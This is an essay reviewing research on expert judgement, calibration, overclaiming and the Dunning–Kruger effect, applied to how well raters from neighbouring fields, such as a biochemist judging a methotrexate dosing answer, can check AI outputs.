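Researchers disagreed for decades about whether experts have good judgement. In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) traced much of the disagreement to which experts they had studied. Decision-making researchers had mostly studied people who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while cognitive researchers had mostly studied experts in fields such as physics, where the subject matter is stable.

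Shanteau found evidence of expertise in groups including livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, accountants and grain inspectors, and poor performance in stockbrokers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. The successful groups tended to have predictable outcomes, plenty of experience, good feedback, and material that does not change while they judge it. Raters of AI answers have at least the last of these, since the text they judge stays the same.

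Nurses, physicians and auditors judge some tasks in their own field well and others poorly. An auditor, for example, may be good at checking money owed by customers and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and believe it is the rule in most professions. Weather forecasters, for instance, predict rain better than hail. Even a pharmacology specialist is therefore likely to judge some pharmacology answers poorly, so the line between specialists and raters from neighbouring fields is less sharp than job titles suggest.

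Kahneman had spent much of his career demonstrating errors in intuitive judgement, while Klein had spent much of his studying its successes, such as those of firefighters. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. Both accept the psychologist Herbert Simon's view that skilled intuition is recognition, in which something in the situation brings a stored memory to mind. For example, experienced nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests confirmed it, though at first they could not explain how. Interviewers eventually identified the signs the nurses were using, some of which were not yet in the medical literature.

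People can trust an expert's intuition only if the environment contains regular cues and the expert has had the chance to learn them through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Babies with infections show early signs, and a nurse soon finds out which babies were ill. There are no comparable signs of a share's future price, because if public information predicted it, the price would already have moved. Many years of trading therefore can't produce a trustworthy hunch about it.

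The biochemist's laboratory work meets both conditions. Enzymes behave much the same way from week to week, and an experiment based on a wrong idea usually fails fairly soon. Methotrexate dosing also has regular cues, since the standard schedule is on the label and a pharmacologist learns to be alarmed by the word "daily". But the biochemist has never practised dosing or been corrected on it, so their impression that "7.5 mg once a day" looks fine is no evidence that the dose is right, however good their impressions of enzymes are.

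Rating answers could teach raters about dosing, but only if they learn which of their verdicts were wrong. A rater who approves 5,000 answers without ever hearing which were bad gets practice but no feedback. The cues to a bad answer may also change, because AI systems change quickly and a rater who has learned to spot one model's typical mistakes may find that the next model makes different ones.

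Bad feedback can be worse than none. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who was often right about which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues without washing his hands, and so infected them. A company that scored raters by how often they agreed with one another could also reward bad judgement, because biochemists who all wrongly approved the daily dose would all get full marks.

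### Whether checking is easier than doing

Scalable oversight depends heavily on the hope that people can check work they could not have done, and sometimes they plainly can. Kahneman and Klein give the example of a puzzle in which people look for one word that goes with "dive", "light" and "rocket". Few people find the answer quickly, but everyone can see that "sky" is right once they hear it. Similarly, in chess, Bobby Fischer and Garry Kasparov saw patterns that other grandmasters could not find on their own but could recognise as sound when someone led them through them.

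Checking is easy in these cases because the checker already knows everything the check requires. English speakers know the words "skydive", "skylight" and "skyrocket", so they only need to try each one. Similarly, the biochemist might not have come up with the sentence about folinic acid in the methotrexate answer, but they can trace the pathway and confirm that folinic acid bypasses the blocked enzyme.

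Checking becomes much harder when the fault depends on something the checker has never learned. In another experiment that Schunn and Anderson describe, Schraagen (1993) asked people to design a study of what drinkers taste in Coca-Cola, compared with Pepsi and a third brand. The participants included psychologists who specialised in the senses, psychologists from other areas, and students. The psychologists from other areas worked as systematically as the specialists and more systematically than the students, but other specialists rated their designs much worse than the specialists' designs. Their plans were logical but, for practical reasons, unlikely to work.

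Schraagen tested whether people could design a study, so applying the result to checking one is an inference. Still, a psychologist who doesn't know why a certain kind of taste test fails in practice has no reason to reject someone else's plan for one, because its logic could look sound. Similarly, the biochemist can't tell by reasoning about enzymes that the daily dose of methotrexate is a mistake.

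A rater from a neighbouring field may be quite good at raising valid objections to an answer, but it may still be unsafe to rely on them for final approval. Approving an answer requires ruling out every mistake that matters, including kinds the rater has never heard of.

People also skip checks they could easily do. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents. A few seconds' arithmetic rules this out, because the bat would then cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents. According to Kahneman and Klein, about half of students at top universities such as MIT get it wrong, as do up to 90% at less selective ones. These students can add, but they don't check because the wrong answer feels right, as the daily dose might to the biochemist.

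### Judging oneself

Some professionals know where their expertise ends. Klein found that weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists usually resist requests to judge matters outside their competence. A structural engineer, for example, will refer the question to a chemical engineer, or to a structural engineer who works with other materials. Kahneman and Klein associate this caution with professions that have standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for mistakes.

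Kahneman's own experience was less encouraging. As a young man in the Israeli army, he assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate, a feeling he later named the illusion of validity. Kahneman and Klein conclude that sound and unsound intuitions feel the same, and that confidence often depends on how well the information fits together, as it does in the methotrexate answer, whatever the quality of that information.

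If metacognition were a general ability, a rater who monitored their own judgement well in one field should also do so in another. To test this, researchers give people several tasks, measure their metacognitive efficiency (meta-d′/d′) on each, and look for a correlation between tasks. Most early studies that compared memory with vision found no significant correlation. But these studies had only 23 to 52 participants, as Mazancieux, Fleming and colleagues (2020) point out in *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?* If the true correlation were 0.4, a study with 23 people would fail to detect it about half the time. One study did find a correlation of 0.47 between a memory task and a visual one, though the researchers thought outliers had probably inflated it.

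According to Mazancieux and colleagues, a meta-analysis by Rouault and colleagues found a correlation between different perceptual tasks, such as those using sight, hearing and touch, but unclear evidence of one between vision and memory.

Mazancieux and colleagues recruited 181 young adults in Grenoble to get a more stable estimate. Each person did 40 trials on each of four tasks: remembering pairs of words, answering general-knowledge questions, saying which of two circles contained more dots, and adding up the numbers in a string while keeping track of its letters. After every answer they rated their confidence from 0 to 100%. Average confidence correlated across tasks, so people who felt sure about dots also tended to feel sure about general knowledge. Metacognitive efficiency correlated significantly in five of the six pairs of tasks, including some in which performance did not.

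With only 40 trials per task, the researchers used the hierarchical model HMeta-d to estimate the correlations for the whole group. They had preregistered a different analysis, based on the type-2 area. They had good reason to switch, because that measure varies with task performance, but the change makes the finding a little less secure.

Other experiments suggest a mixture of general and task-specific ability. *Domain-General and Domain-Specific Patterns of Activity Supporting Metacognition in Human Prefrontal Cortex* (2018) compared 24 people's metacognitive efficiency on memory and perception, using an index that is zero when the two are identical. The paper presents the average of 0.95 as a sign of task-specific limits, but random error in the scores would push the index above zero even if the underlying abilities were equal. *Psychiatrically relevant signatures of domain-general decision-making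 and metacognition in the general population* (2022) reports significant correlations between a knowledge task and a visual one. Efficiency was higher on the knowledge task, possibly because people can keep consulting what they know while rating their confidence, whereas the memory of a brief image fades.

A correlation between tasks only shows that people keep roughly the same rank. If every rater's metacognitive efficiency halved when they moved from their own field to a neighbouring one, the correlation between the two fields would be perfect. An overseer could use it to pick the raters who best judge their own accuracy, but all of them would be worse at recognising their own mistakes than before. None of these experiments compared people inside and outside the field they trained in, so they can't be used to estimate how large such a drop might be.

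The finding about average confidence is more worrying for oversight. If people carry their usual confidence into a field where they are right less often, they become overconfident without feeling any different. A biochemist who is 85% sure on average and right 85% of the time in biochemistry has no bias there. If they are still 85% sure on average in pharmacology but right only 65% of the time, they are overconfident by 20 points.

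Some people give good probabilities outside their own specialism. A US intelligence research agency sponsored forecasting tournaments in which thousands of people estimated the chances of political events, and each year the organisers named the most accurate 2% "superforecasters". They came from fields including law, photography and biochemistry, and none was a specialist in the full range of topics. *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) reports that superforecasters' Brier scores were about 30% better than those of US intelligence analysts on the same questions. It also reports that they did as well as or better than ordinary forecasters and students on tests of reasoning, such as problems in updating a probability after new evidence.

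Good judgement about uncertainty can therefore carry over between subjects. But superforecasters are a small group chosen for their accuracy, and they worked in teams, revised their forecasts and studied their past mistakes. Someone working alone with three minutes to rate a medical answer can do very little of this.

### Why more knowledge need not reduce overconfidence

Raters could also learn more about the neighbouring field. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, tested whether people who know more about a topic are less overconfident about it. They gave 40 questions to 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, and 43 information technology (IT) professionals. Half the questions were about the university and half about the IT industry. For each question, participants gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the right answer,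 such as the percentage of the university's students who were graduate students (13.9%). Each group knew more about one topic and less about the other, so the researchers could separate the effect of knowledge from general differences between the groups, such as age.

On questions that asked for a percentage, the more knowledgeable people's ranges contained the right answer 44% of the time, and the less knowledgeable people's 41%. The difference was not statistically significant, and both figures should have been about 90%. But knowledge did bring the middle of the range closer to the truth, and it made the range narrower and so more informative.

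A simplified model shows how these improvements can leave overconfidence unchanged. Suppose a person's best guesses are off by a bell-shaped error with standard deviation σ, and they allow a margin of h on either side of each guess. Then:

Hit rate = probability that a standard normal variable falls between −h/σ and h/σ

A hypothetical novice has a σ of 20 percentage points and allows a margin of 11 points either way, so h/σ is 0.55 and the hit rate is 42%. A better-informed person has a σ of 12, and with the novice's margin their hit rate would be 64%. But they feel surer and allow only 6.6 points, so h/σ is again 0.55 and the hit rate is again 42%. Both would need margins about three times as wide to reach 90%.

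McKenzie and colleagues think people narrow their ranges because they want to be informative as well as right. If a house sells for $525,000, many people would find an estimate of $480,000 to $520,000 more useful than one of $200,000 to $800,000, though only the wider one contains the price. People can also see immediately whether a range is narrow, but may have to wait a long time to find out whether it was correct.

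The confidence of a rater who marks answers as accurate or inaccurate could similarly rise with their knowledge, even though they give no range to narrow. If a course in pharmacology raised a biochemist's judging accuracy from 65% to 75% and their average confidence from 80% to 90%, they would make ten fewer mistakes per hundred verdicts but still be overconfident by 15 points.

The result differed slightly for questions about quantities, such as the number of personal computers shipped in a year. More knowledgeable people's ranges contained the right answer 43% of the time, compared with 36% for less knowledgeable people. The more knowledgeable people made smaller errors and did not give narrower ranges overall, so their hit rate was higher. McKenzie and colleagues suspect that the students struggled to make their ranges wide enough for IT quantities, which averaged over 27 billion, but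 they did not test this explanation. They expect the two groups' hit rates to be similar in most cases.

Their participants knew about the topics but did not regularly make such estimates, so they were somewhat like raters from a neighbouring field. Studies of professionals doing more familiar tasks have had mixed results. When experts and sophisticated novices predicted exchange rates, the experts' predictions were better, but both groups' 90% ranges contained the actual rate only 40% to 56% of the time. Auditors did far better in another study, where 93% of their 98% ranges contained the right figure, but the experimenters had first trained them to express uncertainty. Yates, McDaniel and Brown (1991) asked whether novices might forecast share prices better than people who knew more about finance. McKenzie and colleagues report that graduate finance students in that study were more overconfident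 than undergraduates.

Experts can be well calibrated in their own work. Mellers and colleagues cite research showing that meteorologists, professional bridge players and racetrack bookmakers are. All of them soon find out whether they were right, but most people who rate AI answers don't.

People nevertheless expect those who know more to be better calibrated. McKenzie and colleagues described their experiment to 136 other students and asked them to predict the results for the percentage questions. The students predicted that 90% ranges would contain the right answer 48% of the time for the less knowledgeable people and 75% of the time for the more knowledgeable. The actual figures were 41% and 44%. An overseer who thought the same way would give much more weight to "90% sure" from a biochemist than from a lay rater, and might be wrong to do so even if the biochemist made fewer mistakes.

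## How partial knowledge raises confidence

After marking an AI answer as accurate, an overseer can decide how far to trust that verdict by going back over the answer and asking which parts they were able to check. A much quicker way is to ask whether the subject is close to their field. A biochemist who uses the quicker method on the methotrexate answer will probably feel fairly sure of all of it, including the dose, because a drug that blocks an enzyme is close to biochemistry.

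Glenberg and Epstein call the quick method self-classification. People who use it classify themselves as experts or non-experts in a field, and base their confidence on that label instead of on how well they understood the text.

### Judging the field instead of the text

Earlier experiments found that readers could hardly tell which texts they had understood. This puzzled Glenberg and Epstein, whose own experience of reading suggested otherwise. They realised they had mostly been thinking of texts in their own specialism, so they tested whether expertise improves readers' judgement of their own understanding.

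The participants were 70 people at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who had taken at least two university courses in physics or in music theory. Some had taken as many as 11 in physics or 15 in music. A graduate student in each field wrote 16 one-paragraph texts, each explaining a single principle. One of the music texts described the theory of organic unity, which compares a musical work to a living body in which every part is essential.

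On each of two days, participants read eight physics texts and eight music texts, alternating between the two subjects. After the day's reading, they returned to each topic in turn and rated from 1 to 6 how confident they were that they could tell whether an inference from the text's main principle was true or false. They then judged one such inference and rated their confidence in that answer. Finally, they predicted how they would do on another inference from the same text and judged that one too.

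Participants got 79% of the first physics inferences right and 72% of the music ones, but their predictions barely distinguished the inferences they would get right from those they would get wrong. Gamma, the measure of resolution, averaged 0.02 for physics and 0.06 for music. It rose to 0.36 and 0.42 when they judged their answers after giving them. Both sets of judgments were about the same answers, so a faulty test can't explain the low figures for the predictions.

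Each student made only three to five mistakes per field, so the individual gammas were very noisy. The average gammas for predictions come from 50 people and have a margin of error of about 0.15. The students may therefore have been able to predict their own success slightly, but much less well than they could judge it after answering.

The more physics a student had taken, the less their predictions were worth on physics texts. Glenberg and Epstein fitted an equation:

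Predicted gamma on physics texts = 0.374 − 0.117 × (physics courses) − 0.021 × (music courses)

A student with no physics and an average amount of music would have a gamma of 0.32. Adding an average amount of physics, about two and a half courses, lowers it to 0.02. A student with five physics courses and no music would get about 86% of the physics inferences right, compared with 73% for someone who had taken neither subject, but would have a gamma of −0.21, meaning they would tend to feel surer beforehand about the inferences they went on to get wrong. The −0.21 is uncertain because a student with 86% accuracy makes only about two mistakes in 16 texts, and a badly worded question could easily cause one of them. Extra music courses also went with slightly lower gamma on music texts, but the effect was not significant.

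The best evidence for self-classification comes from a simulation. For 43 of the students, Glenberg and Epstein set aside the real confidence ratings and replaced them with two numbers calculated from the courses each student had taken:

Simulated confidence on physics texts = 4.53 + 0.16 × (physics courses) − 0.08 × (music courses)

Simulated confidence on music texts = 4.75 + 0.10 × (music courses) − 0.13 × (physics courses)

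The simulation gives a student with five physics courses and no music courses a rating of 5.3 for every physics text and 4.1 for every music text. Over all 32 texts, these simulated ratings predicted performance with an average gamma of 0.22, compared with 0.20 for the students' own ratings. Someone who had seen only a list of the students' courses could therefore predict their performance about as well as the students could after reading the texts.

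The comparison slightly favors the course lists. Gamma leaves out ties, and the simulated ratings are tied for any two texts in the same field, so only comparisons between physics and music count for them. The students' ratings were also scored on comparisons within each field, where they did badly, which lowered their average. Their ratings may have separated the two fields better than the course lists did. Even so, a student could look fairly self-aware across both fields without knowing anything about which texts they had understood.

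Students varied their ratings within a field, giving higher ratings to topics that felt familiar. But familiarity ratings for each text predicted success no better (0.23) than the two simulated numbers.

The students also readily went back to relying on the label. They judged their answer to a question about a text fairly well, but when they then predicted how they would do on another question about the same text, gamma returned to 0.02 for physics and 0.06 for music. Glenberg and Epstein had found in an earlier experiment, with texts on assorted subjects, that people learned something from the first question, and they suspect that the setting explains the difference. The students in the later experiment knew they had been chosen for their courses, and the alternation of physics and music kept reminding them which texts were in their own field. A company might have the same effect on a biochemist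 by hiring them for their doctorate and heading their task list "life sciences", though this is a guess from an experiment on students.

An overseer could not have used the first day's results to pick out people with good self-knowledge. People with higher average confidence on the first day tended to have higher average confidence on the second (correlation 0.84), but the correlation between days was −0.03 for gamma, which measures how well a person's confidence tracks their accuracy.

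Physics and music are far apart, which limits what the experiment can tell us about neighbouring fields. Self-classification helped the students modestly, because they classified themselves correctly and did better in the field they knew. A biochemist could just as easily tell biochemistry from music theory, but may well count pharmacology as roughly their own subject, which is accurate for questions about enzymes but not about doses. If so, they would lose even that modest benefit. This is an inference from how self-classification works, since Glenberg and Epstein did not test neighbouring fields.

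### Whether knowledge makes resolution worse

Later researchers have had trouble repeating the finding that expertise harms resolution. In *Expertise and the Illusion of Comprehension*, Jee, Wiley and Griffin identified several difficulties with the 1987 experiment and ran a modified version. People who knew more about the subject understood the texts better and were surer of their understanding, but their resolution was not significantly different. The same researchers published another test in 2009, in which people who knew a lot or a little about baseball read texts about baseball and other topics. According to *Blocked Presentation Leads Participants to Overutilize Domain Familiarity as a Cue* (2023), resolution again did not depend on expertise.

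In a recent set of experiments, students who knew more about a subject were worse at predicting which new facts about it they would remember. Witherby, Carpenter and Smith (2023), in *Exploring the relationship between prior knowledge and metacognitive monitoring accuracy*, tested students' knowledge of American football and cooking, then taught them invented facts, such as that the Tampa Bay Buccaneers' mascot was originally called Pirate Pete. Knowledgeable students more often remembered facts they had expected to forget, so at least some of their poor predictions came from being too cautious rather than overconfident.

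Witherby and colleagues also asked students for their confidence after each answer. The accuracy of these ratings was unrelated to prior knowledge, as Glenberg and Epstein had also found. This is the more relevant result for raters, who normally say how sure they are after reaching a verdict. But approving an AI answer can differ from answering a question. A student who tries to verify an inference and can't remember the principle notices the gap, whereas a biochemist can approve "7.5 mg once a day" without trying to remember anything. The biochemist's confidence may then be more like the students' predictions.

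Sparse data may also hide differences. *Blocked Presentation* re-examines a 2014 experiment by Shanks and Serra, in which 50 students studied ten facts from each of ten subjects. Only 10 students had a gamma that could be calculated for every subject, and among them, resolution did not vary with how well they knew the subject. When the researchers counted each missing value as zero to include all 50 students, resolution was slightly better in familiar subjects. Together, the experiments don't give good reason to expect a biochemist to have better or worse resolution in pharmacology than a lay rater.

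### Confidence in wrong answers

The evidence that familiarity raises confidence is much more consistent. In *Overconfidence in Ignorant Experts* (1981), Bradley had undergraduates rank their knowledge of 12 subjects, take a short test on each, and rate their confidence in every answer. According to Glenberg and Epstein's summary, students did better in subjects they ranked higher, so the rankings were partly accurate. But in those subjects they were also more confident in their wrong answers, and less able or less willing to admit that they didn't know.

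This could do a lot of damage even if resolution stayed the same. Suppose a biochemist is typically 65% sure when wrong about geology and 85% sure when wrong about pharmacology, and is told to escalate any judgment they are less than 80% sure of. Most of their geology mistakes will go to a specialist, but most of their pharmacology mistakes won't, even if they make fewer of them. The figures are invented, but the pattern follows directly from Bradley's result if raters behave as the students did.

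The 2014 experiment showed a similar pattern for predictions. Students ranked subjects ranging from atmospheric science to the performing arts by how well they knew them, then estimated the probability that they would remember each new fact. The better they knew a subject, the more facts they remembered from it, but their predictions rose even faster. They were overconfident in almost every subject, and most overconfident in the ones they knew best.

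*Blocked Presentation* found the same pattern in further experiments when students studied facts from ten subjects, grouped by subject. Grouping caused students to rely too heavily on familiarity. Warning them about this tendency made no difference, nor did changing whether they ranked the subjects before or after studying. Rating companies control the order of tasks, so they could easily mix subjects in a rater's queue. It is less clear whether this would help, because Glenberg and Epstein thought that alternating two fields had encouraged self-classification. The contrast among ten mixed subjects may be less obvious than the contrast between two.

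Nearly all of these participants were students. In *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts*, Han and Dunning (2024) compared the confidence of experts in climate science, psychological statistics and investment with that of non-experts answering the same questions. The experts were less overconfident on average. The John Templeton Foundation's *the overconfidence game*, which describes the research, explains that this could be because they got more questions right. They were more confident about what they knew, but no more aware of what they didn't know. A specialist's confident mistakes are therefore less frequent than other people's, but just as hard to spot. A rater from a neighbouring field might be as confident as a specialist and make more mistakes, although Han and Dunning did not test this.

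### Confidence in tasks that nobody can do

People don't need much knowledge to become overconfident. In *A Little Learning*, Fischhoff and Slovic (1978) expected a small amount of useless study to make people think they had learned something. In eight experiments, they mostly found that people were overconfident before they had studied anything.

In the first experiment, 52 people studied ten handwritten copies of the same Latin sentence, half by Americans and half by Europeans. One group saw labels giving the writers' continents and the other did not. Both groups then classified ten new samples and gave a probability, from 50% to 100%, that each answer was right. The group with labels got 77% right and was, on average, 74.5% confident. This accuracy contradicted Fischhoff and Slovic's belief that nobody could learn to tell the samples apart in five minutes. They had chosen samples that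 students had classified with about chance accuracy.

In another experiment, participants had to diagnose stomach ulcers as malignant or benign from seven signs, such as the ulcer's size and whether it had a regular contour. They again learned from the labels. In the next three tasks, which were harder, participants had to predict from price charts whether shares would rise or fall, pick the winner from three racehorses using 26 pieces of information about each, and decide whether small drawings by children came from Europe or Asia.

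| Task | Correct, with labels | Confidence, with labels | Correct, no labels | Confidence, no labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting | 77.0% | 74.5% | 53.3% | 64.5% |
| Ulcers | 76.3% | 70.2% | 58.5% | 59.9% |
| Shares | 49.3% | 64.3% | 44.0% | 67.1% |
| Horse racing (chance is 33%) | 41.5% | 60.3% | 39.1% | 65.1% |
| Children's drawings | 54.1% | 66.7% | 52.3% | 67.7% |
| Drawings, after a warning | 57.7% | 63.1% | 45.6% | 62.7% |

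Labelled examples raised people's confidence only when they taught people something, and then by about the right amount. When the examples taught them nothing, their confidence was already too high and did not rise. People who saw no labels were about 65% confident, almost regardless of the task. In the last experiment, participants who took the test without studying first were still 62% to 65% confident on the same kinds of task.

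The method makes overconfidence look somewhat worse than it is. On an impossible task with two options, people can avoid overconfidence only by answering 50% every time, because the scale has no answers below 50% to balance those above it. So Fischhoff and Slovic repeated the drawings task and told people it might well be impossible and that they could answer 50% throughout if they felt totally uncertain. Only 6 of the 76 participants did so, and average confidence fell by about five points.

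Fischhoff and Slovic suggest that thinking of a rule is enough to make people believe it. A person with no medical training can decide that "rugal pattern", one of the ulcer signs, sounds malignant, and then has a reason for every verdict. They also noticed how someone who isn't given the correct labels might seem to confirm a rule. A person who thinks Europeans write with more loops picks out the loopiest samples as clearly European, looks at them again, and finds that they have loops. Raters who never learn which of their verdicts were wrong could do the same with AI answers. For instance, they could trust answers that explain a mechanism, then notice how many of the answers they judged good explain one.

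The handwriting and ulcer results are encouraging for the biochemist, because a little real learning improved people's accuracy and their confidence kept pace with it. But someone with no training may also start out 65% confident, so a lay rater's confidence in the dose would not necessarily be lower than the biochemist's. Biochemistry also offers many more plausible rules for judging a dose than loops offer for judging handwriting. The biochemist might reason that a drug that blocks an enzyme must be taken every day to keep it blocked, which sounds sensible but would support the dangerous answer.

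### Claiming to know things that don't exist

Proving that someone has overrated their knowledge can be hard, since they may know something the test missed. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking about things that don't exist, as Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning did in a 2015 paper on what psychologists call overclaiming.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Self-Proclaimed Experts More Vulnerable to the Illusion of Knowledge* describes an experiment in which 100 people rated their general knowledge of personal finance and then their knowledge of 15 financial terms. Twelve terms were real, such as "inflation" and "home equity", and the researchers had made up the other three: "pre-rated stocks", "fixed-rate deduction" and "annualized credit". People who thought they knew more about finance claimed more knowledge of the invented terms. The same happened in biology, literature, philosophy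 and geography.

Part of this could come from people who claim to know a lot about everything, but *Experts are especially prone to claiming they know more than they do* (Fradera, 2015) reports that the pattern held when the researchers allowed for that. People might also have been trying to impress the researchers, so the researchers warned some participants that the list contained invented terms, which gave anyone who wanted to look clever a reason to spot them. The warned participants were more cautious overall, but those who considered themselves knowledgeable still claimed to recognise more of the fakes, such as "meta-toxins".

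In the last experiment, the researchers randomly assigned people to take an easy quiz about famous American cities, a hard quiz about obscure places, or no quiz. The easy quiz led people to rate their knowledge of geography more highly, and they then claimed to know more places that don't exist, including Cashmere, Oregon. This is the strongest of the results because the assignment was random and the quiz could hardly have taught them anything about Cashmere, so the feeling of expertise must have caused the extra claims. Rating an AI answer may have a similar effect, with a biochemist who has just confirmed three easy sentences about enzymes becoming too confident in judging the dose that follows. However, nobody in the experiment rated an AI answer, and one answer is much shorter than a quiz.

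The experiments sorted people by how much they thought they knew, although Fradera's headline calls them experts. In *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?*, Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2024) separated how much people thought they knew from how much they really knew. Combining 17 of their own studies, they found that real knowledge made people less likely to overclaim, while thinking of themselves as experts made them more likely to do so. They found support for this in comparisons of experts with novices in medicine and developmental psychology, and in an experiment that changed how much people knew. They describe the protection that real knowledge gives against overclaiming as modest.

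The two effects can both be real even though people who know more usually think they know more. A simplified equation shows how:

Overclaiming = a + b × (self-rated expertise) − c × (actual knowledge)

Here a, b and c are positive numbers. If a course raises someone's knowledge by one unit and their opinion of their own expertise by two, their overclaiming changes by 2b − c. They will overclaim less than before if c is more than twice b, and otherwise they will overclaim more or stay the same. The equation leaves out the paper's finding that knowledge reduces overclaiming most in people who consider themselves experts. This is reassuring about specialists, but raters from neighbouring fields are more worrying because they may consider themselves near-experts without having a specialist's knowledge.

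Atir and colleagues also found that knowledgeable people decided more automatically whether they knew a term. People who knew less were more likely to think it over, and may have convinced themselves that it was familiar. If that applies to raters, telling a biochemist to think harder about an unfamiliar term could make them more likely to believe they know it, unless they also look it up.

Introductory courses seem to increase overclaiming. *Learning More Than You Can Know* (Atir and Dunning, 2025) compared students who had taken an introductory finance class with students in a control class. The finance students claimed more familiarity with invented finance terms and were more confident that they could answer questions about these terms, even when money was at stake. A class in psychology and law had the same effect, and overclaiming was still higher two years later.

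Students choose their classes, so those who took finance might have differed from the others in ways the comparison missed. In two further experiments, Atir and Dunning therefore randomly assigned people to a short training on GPS or on an unrelated topic. Those who learned about GPS claimed more knowledge of invented GPS terms. They were also more confident about real material the training hadn't covered, even compared with people who did equally well on the test.

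According to Atir and Dunning, the training worked by making people feel more expert and by giving them a basic framework into which they could fit a plausible but wrong meaning for an unknown term. If an AI answer mentioned a "folate rescue ratio" (a term invented for this example), a lay rater would have no idea what it meant and might look it up. A biochemist knows that folates matter and that folinic acid rescues cells from methotrexate, so they could quickly work out a sensible meaning and read on. AI systems do sometimes make up terms and references, but this example applies the GPS result to people with far more training in a related field than an introductory course provides. Their extra knowledge might protect them, as it protected the experts in the 2024 paper, or it might only make the invented meanings more convincing.

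### Epistemic trespassing

In *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019), the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne asks what experts ought to believe about questions in fields where they lack competence. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, a chemist with two Nobel prizes who insisted, against the findings of medical researchers, that large doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds. Pauling knew a great deal about the vitamin as a molecule, so he was in effect a neighbouring-field rater of medical claims.

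Ballantyne's case for modesty can be set out in four premises and a conclusion:

1. To judge a question reliably, a person needs the evidence that bears on it and the skills to interpret that evidence.
2. Fields differ in their evidence and skills, so an expert in one field usually lacks some of what another field requires.
3. Experts who judge questions in another field therefore have good reason to suspect that they are missing something that could overturn their verdict.
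4. People who have good reason to suspect this should not be confident in the verdict.
5. So trespassers should usually be much less confident than they are, unless they can show that their case is an exception.

The second premise concerns how far expertise carries over. General research skills seem to transfer between related fields, as they did for the psychologists who designed memory experiments, so a trespasser could reply that their skills are good enough. This reply works only when the missing evidence is unimportant, so it fails for the methotrexate answer, where that evidence matters.

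The third premise gives experts a reason for doubt, but they can act on it only if they notice they have left their field. The experiments on self-classification and overclaiming suggest they may not notice. Some boundaries are obvious, such as the one between physics and music, but the methotrexate answer moves from biochemistry into clinical practice between two sentences, with no change of tone.

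Critics of a strict rule against judging outside one's field can point out that many questions span several fields. One example is whether someone taking methotrexate for arthritis should also take folic acid. A biochemist can explain why the vitamin might reduce side effects and why it might also weaken the drug. A rheumatologist knows how patients fare, and a statistician can tell whether the trials were large enough to settle the question. If only people with every relevant competence could judge, hardly anyone could. Excluding the biochemist would also remove a useful check, since a rheumatologist might miss an error about the enzyme that methotrexate blocks.

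Ballantyne accepts that such questions are common and calls them "hybridized". He thinks they make the problem larger, because each specialist who answers one alone is trespassing on somebody else's field. That seems right about confidence in the whole answer. But it is a reason to ask the biochemist about the parts they can judge and to find somebody else for the rest, and the critics are right that it is no reason to exclude the biochemist. Dividing the work this way is easier with an answer made of separate sentences than with advice that depends on weighing everything together.

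The argument also concerns how confident people should be, not whether they may answer. If a company requires the biochemist to rate the dose, the biochemist can do so without harmful trespassing by marking it "accurate" with 55% confidence, provided the form has a space for that number.

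## Why the least skilled can appear to overestimate themselves most

A biochemist who notices the limits of their knowledge will mark the dose "accurate" with only 55% confidence. *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (Kruger and Dunning, 1999) proposes the theory that people who lack a skill are the worst at noticing this, because noticing takes the same skill. If that is right, the raters who most need to escalate are the least likely to do it. The theory offers an explanation for the Dunning–Kruger effect, the pattern in which the least skilled appear to overestimate themselves most. Other researchers have found the same pattern many times since, but it can also appear when the theory is false.

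### The 1999 experiments

Kruger and Dunning ran four studies with Cornell University students. In the first, 65 students rated how funny 30 jokes were, and the researchers scored them by how closely their ratings followed those of seven professional comedians. (The researchers dropped an eighth comedian, whose ratings were unrelated to the others'.) In the second, 45 students answered 20 logic questions from a practice book for law-school admission. In the third, 84 students answered 20 questions on English grammar. In the fourth, 140 students attempted ten card puzzles. Each puzzle showed four cards, such as A, 7, B and 4, and a rule, such as "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an odd number on the other". Students had to choose which cards to turn over to test the rule (here, A and 4).

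The students also ranked themselves against other students on a scale from 0 to 99, with 50 as exactly average. In the last three studies, they guessed how many questions they had got right as well. Kruger and Dunning sorted the students into quarters by score and plotted each quarter's average self-ranking beside its true average rank. True rank climbs steeply from the bottom quarter to the top, while self-ranking is much flatter and mostly above the middle of the scale. On average, the bottom quarter therefore ranked themselves far too high and the top quarter slightly too low.

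| Test | Bottom quarter: true rank | Bottom quarter: own estimate | Top quarter: true rank | Top quarter: own estimate | Bottom quarter: questions right | Bottom quarter: own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 12 | 62 | 86 | 68 | 9.6 of 20 | 14.2 |
| Grammar | 10 | 61 | 89 | 70 | 9.2 of 20 | 12.9 |
| Cards | 13 | 53 | 90 | 79 | 0.3 of 10 | 5.5 |

In the humour study, the bottom quarter ranked at the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves at the 58th. Scientific American points out that rankings make the pattern look more dramatic than scores do. On the logic test, the bottom quarter overestimated their scores by 4.6 questions out of 20, or 23% of the test, but overestimated their rank by 50 places out of 100.

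Kruger and Dunning argue that unskilled people carry a "dual burden". Someone who doesn't know a grammar rule will break it and then miss the mistake on rereading, because seeing it requires knowing the rule. People generally pick the answer that seems best to them, so a person who can't see anything wrong with it will assume they did well.

Two further experiments tested this. A few weeks after the grammar test, the top and bottom quarters came back to grade five other students' papers. The top quarter's grades correlated at 0.66 with the true scores, and the bottom quarter's at 0.37. After seeing that others had done worse than they had assumed, the top quarter ranked themselves higher, but the bottom quarter did not lower their own rankings. This part of the study is the closest to rating AI output, because those raters also grade work that isn't their own.

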